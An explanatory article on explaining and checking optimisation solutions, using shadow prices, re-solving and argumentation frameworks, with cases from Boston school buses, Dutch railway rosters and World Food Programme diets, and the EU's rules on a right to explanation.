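# Explaining and checking the solutions of optimisation algorithms

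## What an optimisation model leaves unexplained

Mathematical optimisation uses algorithms to pick the best option from a range too large for anyone to go through by hand. Railways use it to roster crews, school districts use it to route buses, and the United Nations' World Food Programme uses it to decide which foods to buy. The people who work with these choices, or are affected by them, often cannot see the reasons for them. A research literature, most of it from the 2020s, now offers ways to explain them. An explanation can help people understand an answer and notice when it rests on a mistake, but it is much less clear how well the existing methods do the second.

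### Decisions, objective, constraints and data

An *optimisation model* consists of a set of decisions, an objective to minimise or maximise, constraints, and the data that fills them in. The *solver* is the program that searches for the best solution. A solution is *feasible* if it meets every constraint, and a feasible solution is *optimal* if no other has a better objective value.

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, mention a mobile app, Feed Calculator, with which thousands of small farmers in Africa and Asia work out what to feed their cattle. A toy version, with invented numbers, has two decisions: x kilograms of maize at €0.20 a kilogram, and y kilograms of soya meal at €0.50. Maize is 10% protein and soya meal 40%. The farmer needs at least 10 kg of feed containing at least 1.6 kg of protein, as cheaply as possible:

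- minimise 0.20x + 0.50y
- subject to x + y ≥ 10 (weight)
- and 0.10x + 0.40y ≥ 1.6 (protein), with x and y not negative.

The best mix is 8 kg of maize and 2 kg of soya meal, which costs €2.60. This problem is a *linear program* because the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums, and the decisions can take fractional values. Solvers handle very large linear programs quickly.

In an *integer program*, some decisions must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem far harder to solve. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) uses the example of health-care facilities, where a variable is 1 if a facility opens and 0 if it does not. Fifty candidate sites allow about a million billion combinations. An exact solver avoids trying most of them. It splits the problem into cases, calculates a limit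 on how good any solution in each case could be, and discards the case if that limit is no better than the best solution found so far. When no cases remain, it has proved that its best solution is optimal.

A *heuristic* returns a good solution without proving that it is optimal, and on big problems there may be no time for anything more. *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) describes an integer program in which each 0-or-1 variable stands for one possible duty, meaning a day's work for one driver or conductor. The chosen duties must cover every train trip at least once, at the lowest total cost. On a typical Tuesday, the drivers had 14,678 trips to cover. The railway's system, TURNI, found a roster of 971 duties after about four hours and one of 965 after nearly fifteen. It also calculated a lower bound on the cost, which planners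 can use to judge how much the roster might still be improved.

### What a proof of optimality proves

For the cattle feed, the whole proof fits on one line. Multiply the weight constraint by 0.1, leave the protein constraint as it is, and add the two:

0.1(x + y) + (0.10x + 0.40y) = 0.20x + 0.50y ≥ 0.1 × 10 + 1.6 = 2.60

The middle expression is the cost, so no mix that meets both constraints costs less than €2.60. The mix of 8 and 2 costs exactly that, so it is optimal.

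Now suppose the maize is damp and only 7% protein. The recommended mix then holds 8 × 0.07 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.36 kg of protein, 15% less than the cattle need. The proof is still valid because it takes the 10% figure as a premise, so a farmer could not find the error by checking the arithmetic.

Goerigk and colleagues write that optimality can give "a false sense of explainability", for two reasons. Analysts can model the same real problem with different constraints, objectives or estimates, and each model has its own optimal solution. Most exact algorithms also come with no explanation that a non-expert could use. Experts can also find solvers opaque. *pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026), a paper on a software library for analysing solved models, cites interviews by Lawless and colleagues with fifteen developers of optimisation models. The developers trusted the solver but described it as a "magical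 box" that gave an answer without showing the reasons for it.

Part of the difficulty is that "why?" can be a question about the solution, the search algorithm or the model. Suppose a conductor asks why she spends the whole week on the same line. Given everyone else's duties, moving her might leave a trip without a conductor or require an extra duty. The algorithm may also have stopped before it found the roster she would prefer, and the model may have no rule that gives weight to variety. These answers can all be true at once. But if the railway forgot to include variety in the model, a full and accurate answer about the solution could leave that mistake uncorrected.

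### Explaining afterwards, or choosing a readable method

Goerigk and colleagues also separate explainability from interpretability. Explaining a solution means justifying that particular choice, usually after a solver that nobody can follow has produced it. An *interpretable* method needs no separate justification, because the people concerned can follow the method. It might be a small decision tree in which two or three questions about this week's demand lead to one of a handful of prepared plans. Interpretable methods have to be simpler, and they often reach a worse objective value than a commercial solver would.

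The readable method is easier to check in one respect, because its rule makes the decisions and so cannot misdescribe them. An explanation constructed afterwards may misdescribe what the algorithm did, in which case it is not *faithful*. A readable rule can still be a bad one, and a reader has to know something about the problem to see that.

Fellahi points to two general overviews of the topic. De Bock and colleagues (2024) propose a taxonomy and survey explainable AI for operational research, the discipline that applies optimisation and related mathematics to running organisations. Lumbreras and Ciller (2025) discuss why and how to explain optimisation models.

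### Who asks, and what they ask

Kurtz and colleagues distinguish the decision maker, who controls the model and its data, from the stakeholders, whom the decision affects. Their examples include a food supplier that the World Food Programme doesn't buy from, a port that the cheapest supply route bypasses, and a district that gets no health centre. Within the deciding organisation, it also helps to distinguish the analyst who builds the model from the planner who has to use its output to run a depot or a ward, because they want to know different things.

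| Who asks | Question | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Is the model right, and which numbers does the answer hang on? | Sensitivity analysis; solving again with altered data |
| Analyst | Why did the heuristic settle on this solution? | Local explanation: vary the solution slightly and see which features matter |
| Planner | May I change this? | Argumentation framework: a graph of arguments and the attacks between them, here used to test a schedule |
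| Planner | Why can I not have the solution I asked for? | Irreducible infeasible set: constraints that cannot all hold, but can once any one of them goes |
| Person affected | Why not me, and what would have to differ? | Counterfactual explanation: a change in the data, preferably the smallest, that would bring about the outcome the person wants |
| Person affected | What rule decides cases like mine? | A small decision tree or other readable rule |

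A simpler method, what-if analysis, is sometimes enough for the planner and the person affected. To explain to a district why it has no health centre, an analyst forces the model to open one there, solves again, and reports how much overall access to care falls. A counterfactual explanation instead looks for the smallest change in budget, building cost or population that would have put a centre in the district. Kurtz and colleagues recommend using both, partly because the what-if version is generally much easier to compute. They also note that sometimes no change is needed, because several solutions tie for best and the solver happened to return one without a centre in the district. The model then can't justify the choice, and the organisation owes the district a reason from outside it.

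The analyst's first question differs from the others because the evidence that would settle it lies outside the model. The cattle feed example shows how answering someone else's question can leave the analyst's unresolved. Suppose a third supplier offers sunflower cake with 30% protein at €0.45 a kilogram. The cheapest mix contains none of it, and the supplier asks what would have to change for it to be included. For this model, the correct answer is a price below €0.40. If the farmer had entered the damp maize's true protein content of 7%, the threshold would have been about €0.41. The supplier gets a clear, usable answer that is slightly wrong and doesn't show where the error came from.

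### The Boston school bus plan

In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched an open competition for a better way to construct its bus routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won and then built a model that also chose the start time of every school in the district. Bertsimas and Delarue explain in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations* that routes and start times are linked because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times.

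According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the plan would have saved $12 million a year. It would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the average share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. But it would also have changed the start times of 85% of schools, by a median of one hour.

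The district published the new start times in December 2017. *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman in The Regulatory Review, describes elementary schools moving from 9:30 to 7:15 and households juggling as many as three bus schedules. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. The district dropped the start times within weeks but kept the bus routes. It had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people beforehand, but in Goodman's account it had not conveyed how the shifts would alter students' days or let families experiment with the model.

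It is unclear whether a better explanation would have saved the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito says he thinks that people who understood what the algorithm was optimising for would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole. He had co-signed a newspaper article against the plan and came to this view after the MIT team told him their side. This is a guess about what parents would have thought, and Goodman allows that too many families might have found the change unacceptable however anyone explained it. Civil-rights groups also opposed the plan, although it would have given about 54% of students in each major racial group a start between 8 and 9 a.m., which only 39% of white students had before. They argued that lower-income households have less room to rearrange their days.

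That objection is hard to attribute to misunderstanding. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* reports that the proposal did not consider whether parents could get to work on time or manage several children's schedules. Ito adds that the team could have included constraints to prevent extreme results, such as a school day ending at 1:30 p.m. Parents who had never seen the model therefore found real gaps in it by comparing one line of its output with their own morning routines. A list of the goals behind the schedule might have revealed these gaps sooner if the district had shown it to parents early enough and asked what was missing, but it would not have fixed them if the district had used it only to defend the finished plan.

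Some of the same researchers later worked on school start times in San Francisco. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that the district did change its times, saving more than $5 million a year. Lian explains in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that the method was interactive this time because policymakers understand the objectives and constraints but cannot solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but do not know the policy context. The interaction alone may not account for the change. In Darden Ideas to Action's *Optimization for School Schedules*, Delarue says that San Francisco was under legal pressure to change its times and was about to reopen after a year of online teaching, which let it start from scratch.

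### The Dutch railway rosters

The standard example of success comes from Netherlands Railways. Kurtz and colleagues date it to the new timetable of December 2006. In their account, staff found the first schedules boring and accepted them only after changes and a better explanation. The older sources place the unrest five years earlier and attribute it to crew rosters. Huisman (2009), in *The New Dutch Timetable*, writes that the 2006 project compared ten candidate timetables and that the board chose a combination of two, but mentions no dispute with staff.

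In 2001 management at Dutch Railways wanted trains to run on time. Under its new rules, crews would work on fewer routes and, in principle, change trains only at their meal break, so that one late train would delay fewer others. Staff called the result "Church Circles" and went on strike. Eurofound's *New roster introduced at Dutch Railways despite rejection by largest union* (July 2001), an independent report, confirms that the rosters took effect in June even though members of the largest union had voted against them. The settlement allowed the works council, elected by staff, to develop an alternative.

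Abbink and colleagues recount how it did so. The project team talked with 700 employees from all the crew depots, and the request that ran through every discussion was for more variety. It then picked 300 people at random for a series of two-day conferences. Analysts turned the preferences from these meetings into parameters for TURNI, ran the model, and took the results back to the next meeting. This went on for hundreds of runs. The rules that emerged, under the name "Sharing Sweet & Sour", spread the pleasant and unpleasant work across the depots and put a number on monotony:

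repetition in a duty = routes worked in the duty ÷ different routes worked in the duty

Six runs on a single route score 6, and six runs spread over three routes score 2. The average over all duties had to stay below 2.7, and the average at each depot below 3.0. The new rosters started smoothly in December 2002, and the railway estimated its savings at about $4.8 million a year.

TURNI had also produced the rosters that caused the strikes. The model had changed since then, because the staff had in effect added a missing constraint. Explanation played a part too, since the figures showed each side what a proposal would cost, and Abbink and colleagues believe this made the arguments more objective. But staff got better rosters and better information together, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much the information alone was worth. The account also comes from people with a stake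 in it, as its authors include employees of the railway and of ORTEC, the consultancy that advised the works council.

### When the law requires an explanation

Two European Union laws can oblige an organisation to explain an automated decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation uses the data for a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it, so the rule may still apply if a planner merely passes on a solver's output. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025, the court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and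 principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes them as still under negotiation in the summer of 2026. Even on the Court's reading, the right concerns decisions about individuals based on their personal data, so a parent would probably struggle to use it against a citywide school timetable.

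The EU AI Act has its own right to explanation, in Article 86. It covers people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. They can ask whoever uses the system for a clear explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include assigning people to schools and allocating work according to personal traits or behaviour.

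It is uncertain when this right takes practical effect. The Act originally set 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, then postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, the date in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so an organisation that receives a request before December 2027 could well argue that the right does not yet cover any system.

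It could also argue that its optimiser is not an AI system at all. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) support both sides. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques that work from encoded knowledge, but it excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods. It also lists classical heuristics, which apply predefined rules without learning from data, among the systems out of scope. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique of an earlier version, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties finds this hard to reconcile with the Commission's remark that an AI system's objective may be the optimisation of a cost function. A system that produces crew rosters with an integer program could be classified either way. The Commission asks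 for a case-by-case assessment and notes that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

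## Checking a solution by sensitivity analysis and by re-solving

An analyst can check a solution in two ways using only the model and its solver. *Sensitivity analysis* works out how the optimum would respond to a small change in the data, using figures the solver has already calculated. Re-solving is the what-if analysis from the health-centre example. Both take seconds on a small linear program, so an analyst can try them before anything more elaborate.

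### A diet problem with two suppliers

Kurtz and colleagues illustrate their methods with a small version of the World Food Programme's diet problem, using mostly rounded data for Syria. Two suppliers sell beans, rice and wheat, and the buyer wants the cheapest daily ration with enough energy, protein and fat. All prices and nutrients are per 100 g.

| | Beans | Rice | Wheat | Ration needs at least |
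|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, supplier 1 | 800 | 1,003 | 300 | |
| Price, supplier 2 | 1,434 | 1,336 | 500 | |
| Energy (kcal) | 335 | 360 | 330 | 2,100 |
| Protein (g) | 20 | 7 | 12 | 52.5 |
| Fat (g) | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 35 |

The model also caps each purchase at 10 kg per food and supplier. The optimal ration is 1,750 g of wheat from supplier 1, at a cost of 17.5 × 300 = 5,250. Supplier 2 sells nothing, but she would like to sell at least 100 g of beans and 250 g of rice, and wants to know what prevents this.

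### Binding constraints, shadow prices and reduced costs

A constraint *binds* if the solution meets it exactly. The wheat contains 5,775 kcal, far above the 2,100 required, and 210 g of protein, four times the requirement. It contains exactly 35 g of fat, so only the fat requirement binds. The energy and protein requirements have shadow prices of zero because lowering them would save nothing. Each extra gram of required fat takes another 50 g of wheat, which costs 150, so the shadow price of fat is 150.

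Since fat is the only nutrient in short supply, the value of 100 g of a food is 150 times its fat content: 150 for beans, 75 for rice and 300 for wheat. The *reduced cost* of a food is its price minus this value.

| Food | Price | Value of its fat | Reduced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beans, supplier 1 | 800 | 150 | 650 |
| Rice, supplier 1 | 1,003 | 75 | 928 |
| Wheat, supplier 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
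| Beans, supplier 2 | 1,434 | 150 | 1,284 |
| Rice, supplier 2 | 1,336 | 75 | 1,261 |
| Wheat, supplier 2 | 500 | 300 | 200 |

AIMMS (2018), a software company's modelling guide, reads the reduced cost of an unused item as the amount by which its price must fall before the item can enter the solution. Jensen and Bard, in *Sensitivity Analysis*, a university text, read it as the loss per unit if management insists on the item anyway. Both readings follow from an equation that holds for every possible ration, with b, r and w for the amounts of beans, rice and wheat in units of 100 g, and the supplier's number after each letter:

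cost = 5,250 + 150 × (grams of fat above 35) + 650 b1 + 928 r1 + 1,284 b2 + 1,261 r2 + 200 w2

None of the terms after 5,250 can be negative in a feasible ration, so the equation also proves that 5,250 is the lowest possible cost.

These prices hold only within ranges. The shadow price of 150 applies while the fat requirement lies between 12.73 g and 200 g. Below 12.73 g, the energy requirement binds instead. Above 200 g, the ration would exceed the 10 kg cap on supplier 1's wheat, which Kurtz and colleagues added to reduce numerical instability, not for nutritional reasons. The best ration also stays the same while the price of supplier 1's wheat is between 0 and 500, though the ration's cost changes. Above 500, supplier 2's wheat is cheaper.

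### Forcing the request into the model

To answer supplier 2 by re-solving, the analyst adds two constraints, at least 100 g of beans and at least 250 g of rice from her, and runs the solver again. The new ration contains exactly those amounts plus 1,637.5 g of wheat from supplier 1:

1 × 1,434 + 2.5 × 1,336 + 16.375 × 300 = 9,686.5

Meeting her request would raise the cost by 4,436.5, or about 85%. The reduced costs give the same figure without a second run: 1 × 1,284 + 2.5 × 1,261 = 4,436.5. The two figures agree because the solver can reduce the wheat until the ration again contains exactly 35 g of fat. They would differ if the request were for 4 kg of beans, because the beans alone would contain 40 g of fat and the buyer would pay for 5 g more than the ration needs.

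Re-solving can handle such cases, as well as several changes at once and whole-number decisions. But if the request makes the model infeasible, the solver may report little more than that no solution exists, and finding the conflicting constraints is a separate task. And if the solver stops before it has proved optimality, part of the difference between two runs may be noise. The Dutch railway's system saved six duties just by running longer, so a request that appears to add five duties might add none.

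### Looking for mistakes in the model

The diet includes 1,750 g of wheat a day, more than anyone eats, and supplies nearly three times the required energy, which suggests that the model has no sensible source of fat. Jensen and Bard explain that an analyst can test a new item by valuing its contents at the current shadow prices. Cooking oil is almost pure fat, so by this test the first 100 g would be worth about 15,000, fifty times the price of wheat. This result would lead an analyst to ask why the model doesn't include oil. Kurtz and colleagues left it out only to keep the example small. Their full version has it, and the best basket there weighs about 570 g and contains seven foods, including 22 g of oil.

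A wrong number is harder to catch, as with the damp maize. If the wheat really contained 1.5 g of fat per 100 g instead of 2 g, the recommended ration would fall a quarter short on fat, and an analyst could not tell this from the shadow prices and reduced costs. These values still help the analyst decide what to check. AIMMS recommends particular care where a shadow price is large relative to the others and the data behind it are uncertain, which here means the fat figures.

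Standard ranges cover only prices and right-hand sides, which limits their use. Jensen and Bard derive ranges for the coefficients inside the constraints only where these belong to items outside the solution, because changes to the others are "rather complicated to analyze". They add that people usually know such coefficients much more accurately than prices or demands. The protein content of the maize is a counterexample, and the ranges don't cover it because maize is in the mix. Anyone who doubts the figure can change it and re-solve the problem. With 7% protein in the maize, the cheapest mix costs about €2.82 instead of €2.60 and contains 2.73 kg of soya meal instead of 2 kg, a large enough difference to justify testing the maize.

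Few developers seem to work this way. *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) reports the interviews with fifteen developers in full. Five described informal "sniff tests", in which they looked at the output and asked whether it made sense, while only two mentioned sensitivity analysis or additional metrics. One had built a data validator that flagged inputs that broke an expected condition, which is a direct check for wrong numbers. Showing the solution to its intended users often revealed missing requirements, and a transport analyst said that "99% of the time" the customer found something the model had left out. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. It makes sense that people found missing requirements by looking at solutions, because a constraint that nobody wrote down has no shadow price.

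### Where the prices and ranges mislead

Each range assumes that everything else stays fixed. Supplier 1 could raise her wheat price to 450, or supplier 2 could cut hers to 400, without changing the best ration. If both happen, the buyer should switch to supplier 2, although each price is inside its own range. Jensen and Bard point out that when two numbers change, the safe region is a two-dimensional shape rather than an interval. The tolerance approach, a partial remedy from the early 1980s, calculates a percentage by which many numbers can be off at the same time without changing the best solution. For the prices in the diet problem it is 25%, the point at which both suppliers' wheat would cost 375 and the two would tie.

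Ties cause a separate problem. If supplier 2 cuts the price of her beans to exactly 150, rations with and without them cost the same, so the solver may still leave them out.

Sensitivity analysis is harder to interpret when the solution is *degenerate*, meaning that more constraints meet at the optimum than are needed to fix it. Suppose the energy requirement were 5,775 kcal. The same 1,750 g of wheat would still be optimal, but it would meet the fat and energy requirements exactly. A solver could then report a shadow price of 150 for fat and zero for energy, or about 0.91 per kcal for energy and zero for fat. Either pair proves that the ration is optimal. With the second pair, supplier 2's beans appear to break even at about 305. But if she relied on that figure and cut her price to 300, she would sell nothing, because swapping wheat for beans would leave the ration short of fat.

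*Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: Just be careful!* (1997) reviews the problems that standard software can cause and sets out more complete approaches, one of which uses the optimal values themselves. In the example, requiring one more gram of fat would cost 150, while requiring one gram less would save nothing, so both figures are needed. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* also warns that the standard analysis in most commercial packages has shortcomings, "contrary to conventional wisdom".

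Integer programs have no shadow prices of this kind. An analyst can drop the whole-number requirement and use the shadow prices of the resulting linear program, but these may be badly wrong. Fellahi gives an example in which five tasks are assigned to three production lines, each with limited capacity. The cheapest plan costs 43 and uses only 3 of the 6 units of capacity on line A, which suggests that more capacity there would save nothing. The linear program's shadow price for that capacity is 0.5 per unit. Only re-solving shows that one more unit would let line A take a second task and cut the cost by 2, to 41.

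### What pyoptexplain automates

Fellahi's Python library, pyoptexplain, carries out both procedures on models written in any of five common modelling languages. It lists the binding constraints, the slack in the others, the shadow prices and, for linear programs, the reduced costs and ranges, using the user's own names for the constraints. It can also remove or loosen a constraint, or change a price or a limit, and solve again, for one change or a grid of them. Lawless and colleagues found that developers wanted quick answers to questions such as "what happens to Y if I change X?"

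The library withholds any figure that it cannot justify. To test why this matters, Fellahi requested a shadow price for an integer program through six solvers and modelling tools. Five returned an error or an empty result. The sixth, HiGHS, returned 0.0, which a user could easily take to mean that slightly relaxing the constraint would not improve the optimal value. On AFIRO, a standard linear test problem with 27 constraints, HiGHS and two commercial solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX, all found the same optimal value but disagreed about the shadow prices. For one constraint, HiGHS and Gurobi gave a price of −2.27 and CPLEX gave zero. Degeneracy caused the disagreement, and none of the solvers made an error. The library makes the disagreement easy to see, but only for users who run more than one solver.

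Fellahi also timed the library. On a linear program with 200 constraints and 160 variables, it answered each of fifty what-if questions in 1.7 milliseconds with HiGHS, compared with 16.1 milliseconds when it rebuilt the model every time. It saved almost no time on integer programs that were slow to solve. None of these tests involved people looking for a mistake, so they show that the figures are consistent and quick to compute, but not how much they would help an analyst notice mistakes.

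### Whether a non-expert can use the answer

Kurtz and colleagues classify sensitivity analysis as a "factual explanation" and argue that such explanations fail even for the simplest diet problem, because a non-expert cannot follow a linear program or the algorithm that solves it. They also object that sensitivity analysis identifies the changes that would leave the solution unchanged, whereas a rejected supplier wants to know what would alter it. They view what-if analysis more favourably, calling it a partial explanation.

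They are surely right that a supplier could do little with a printout of shadow prices, but she could understand a sentence like this without knowing how the algorithm works: "Your beans would have to cost less than 150, because they contain one gram of fat and we can get a gram of fat from wheat for 150." *Sensitivity Analysis*, a University of Washington lecture, presents reduced costs this way, as break-even prices. Kurtz and colleagues also compute the smallest price changes that would make supplier 2's request optimal, and their answer is 150 for beans and 75 for rice, the same figures as the reduced costs give.

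This defence looks stronger than it should in the diet problem, which has only one binding constraint. In a model with forty binding constraints, the value of the beans would be a sum of forty terms, and the supplier would have to take the total on trust. Kurtz and colleagues tested how to compute their explanations but did not try them on suppliers, so it is unclear how much a non-expert would learn from either kind.

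Explaining the break-even price to the supplier can help find mistakes. She needs only the price, 150, to know what to charge, but from the explanation she also learns that the buyer assumes 100 g of wheat contains 2 g of fat. Since she sells wheat, she may know if that is wrong.

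## Testing a schedule with an argumentation framework

A ward manager often needs to know whether she can change a finished task list, for example by giving one nurse's blood tests to another, and if not, what is wrong with the new list. Shadow prices don't help here, because each task goes wholly to one nurse or another. Researchers at Imperial College London have instead used *argumentation frameworks*, which are directed graphs of arguments and the attacks between them, to check proposed schedules and describe each fault in a sentence.

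### Arguments that attack each other

The theory comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). It represents only which arguments attack which, leaving out their content. In Dung's first example, two people whose countries are at war quarrel about whose government is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the other's government does not recognise his. The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either. The first then adds that her government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. The first two arguments attack each other, and the third attacks the second.

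A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. It is a *stable extension* if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. In the quarrel, the first and third arguments together form the only stable extension. The second argument alone does not qualify because it does not attack the third. Other graphs can have several stable extensions or none. For example, a graph of two arguments that attack each other has two stable extensions, each containing one argument, and a graph whose only argument attacks itself has none.

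Dung also put an assignment problem into this form, the stable marriage problem, in which men and women must be paired so that no two people prefer each other to their partners. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who prefers the partner in the first. The stable extensions are exactly the solutions, because the chosen couples do not overlap and every couple left out includes someone who prefers their current partner. Dung mentions the American system for placing medical graduates in hospitals as a related case. The same approach works for a schedule if the arguments are pairs of a nurse and a task.

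### Which nurse does which job

Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling*, apply the theory to *makespan scheduling*, in which m identical machines share n jobs. Each job j has a length p_j and runs on one machine without interruption. The load C_i of machine i is the total length of its jobs, and the *makespan* is the largest load, which is the time at which the last machine finishes. The optimisation model is short:

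- minimise the makespan
- subject to each job being on exactly one machine.

In the running example, the machines are nurses. Two nurses share three jobs, which take 1, 2 and 1 hours. Someone proposes giving jobs 1 and 2 to nurse 1 and job 3 to nurse 2, so nurse 1 finishes after 3 hours and nurse 2 after 1.

Each possible assignment of a job to a nurse is an argument. With two nurses and three jobs, there are six arguments, written in the form N1J2 for "nurse 1 does job 2". In the *feasibility framework*, two arguments attack each other if they give the same job to different nurses, as N1J1 and N2J1 do. The proposed schedule corresponds to the set {N1J1, N1J2, N2J3}. This set is a stable extension because no member attacks another and together they attack all three arguments outside the set.

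Čyras and colleagues prove that, in general, a schedule is feasible exactly when its set of arguments is a stable extension of the feasibility framework. If two nurses have the same job, two arguments in the set attack each other. If a job has no nurse, nothing in the set attacks the arguments for that job. If every job has exactly one nurse, neither problem arises. The example has eight stable extensions, one for each of the 2 × 2 × 2 ways to assign the jobs.

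### Moves and swaps

A feasible schedule can still be a poor one, so the second framework tests whether a small change would improve it. A machine is *critical* if its load equals the makespan. For every job j on a critical machine i, and every other machine i′, the schedule should meet two conditions:

- *single exchange*: C_i − C_i′ ≤ p_j
- *pairwise exchange*: C_i + p_j′ ≤ C_i′ + p_j, for every job j′ on machine i′ that is shorter than j.

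If the first condition holds, moving job j to machine i′ would make i′ finish no earlier than i does now, so the move gains nothing. If the second holds, swapping jobs j and j′ gains nothing for the same reason, since the swap would give machine i′ a load of C_i′ + p_j − p_j′. Čyras and colleagues call a schedule *efficient* if it is feasible and meets both conditions.

Each schedule has its own *optimality framework*, which starts as a copy of the feasibility framework. If moving job j from i to i′ would improve the schedule, the program deletes the attack from "i does j" on "i′ does j". If swapping j for j′ would improve it, the program adds an attack from "i′ does j′" on "i does j". By a second theorem, the schedule is efficient exactly when its set of arguments is stable in its optimality framework.

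For the two nurses, the program has four possible changes to consider:

- Moving job 1 would bring nurse 2 to 1 + 1 = 2 hours, less than the present 3. The attack from N1J1 on N2J1 goes.
- Moving job 2 would bring nurse 2 to 1 + 2 = 3 hours, which is no better. The attack stays.
- Swapping job 2 for job 3 would leave both nurses with 2 hours. A new attack runs from N2J3 to N1J2.
- Swapping job 1 for job 3 would change nothing, since they are equally long.

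The set {N1J1, N1J2, N2J3} now fails for two reasons, because one of its members attacks another and none of them attacks N2J1. Either repair gives each nurse 2 hours, which is the best possible result because there are 4 hours of work. The manager should not make both repairs. If she moves job 1 and then swaps jobs 2 and 3, nurse 2 ends up with jobs 1 and 2 and finishes after 3 hours. Each piece of advice is valid only for the schedule the program checked.

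### Decisions the user has fixed

A manager may also have information that the solver lacks, for example that a nurse is ill or has volunteered for a task. To include it, Čyras and colleagues build a third graph, the *fixed decision framework*, from the feasibility framework. If the manager rules out an assignment, the program makes its argument attack itself, so no conflict-free set can contain it. If she insists on an assignment, the program removes every attack on its argument, so every stable extension must contain it. A third theorem shows that a schedule is feasible and respects the fixed decisions exactly when its set is stable in this graph.

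Suppose nurse 2 is not qualified for job 2, and nurse 1 must do job 1. Only job 3 can still be assigned freely, and the schedule proposed above, with its makespan of 3, is now the best available. It passes the test for fixed decisions but still fails the test for efficiency. The resulting advice is to move job 1 to nurse 2 or to swap jobs 2 and 3, but each change would break one of the manager's rules. The formal method keeps the two tests separate, so she has to work out for herself that the schedule is as good as her rules allow.

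Čyras and colleagues mishandle cancelled jobs, and explanations ought to expose this kind of mistake. They suggest ruling the job out for every machine, but feasibility still requires some machine to do it, so no stable extension exists and every schedule fails. If a manager leaves the job out, she is told that it is not scheduled, and if she puts it back, she is told that this contradicts a fixed decision. Dung warns that a system without a stable extension does not necessarily contain a "bug", because the problem it describes may have no solution. Here, though, the encoding is at fault, and deleting the job from the data would fix it. The theorem remains true despite the error, so it does not help to find it. The two messages might help, because a manager who sees both can tell that no schedule could meet both requirements.

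### How an attack becomes a sentence

A set of arguments is not stable if there is an attack within it or if it does not attack every argument outside it. Either fault can occur in each of the three frameworks, so there are six kinds of fault, each with its own sentence template.

| Framework | Attack inside the set | Argument outside that the set does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Two machines have the same job | Nobody has this job |
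| Optimality | Swapping these two jobs would improve the schedule | Moving this job would improve the schedule |
| Fixed decisions | This machine has a job that the user ruled out for it | This machine lacks a job that the user required it to do |

The program fills in the numbers. In the example, for the attack from N2J3 on N1J2, it writes that swapping nurse 2's job 3 with nurse 1's job 2 would improve the schedule. For the missing attack on N2J1, it writes that moving job 1 to nurse 2 would shorten the longest shift.

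Čyras and colleagues prove that a schedule fails a test exactly when at least one such explanation exists, and each explanation involves at most two assignments. They chose stable extensions partly because checking whether a given set is stable is quick, even though finding a stable set in an arbitrary graph can be very hard. Building the optimality framework and checking a schedule against it each take at most on the order of n²m² steps. The paper gives a lower figure, nm², for building the framework, but the count in its proof is n²m².

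The templates name jobs and machines but not durations, which limits their use for finding wrong data. Suppose job 3 is entered as 1 hour but really takes 3, and the manager has moved job 1 to nurse 2. The program counts 2 hours for each nurse and accepts the schedule. In reality nurse 2 will work for 4 hours, and moving job 1 back would let both nurses finish after 3. Nurse 2 may know how long job 3 takes, but an explanation without durations gives her nothing to correct. If it read "Jobs 1 and 3 take an hour each, so you finish after 2 hours", she could correct the duration, just as the bean supplier could correct the fat content of wheat.

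### An efficient schedule can be a third too long

If one machine has two jobs of length 5 and another has four jobs of length 2, their loads are 10 and 8. Moving a long job would give loads of 5 and 13, moving a short job would give 12 and 6, and swapping a long job for a short one would give 7 and 11. The schedule therefore passes as efficient with a makespan of 10. Yet both machines would finish at 9 if each took one long job and two short ones. Reaching that schedule requires exchanging one long job for two short ones, which neither condition covers.

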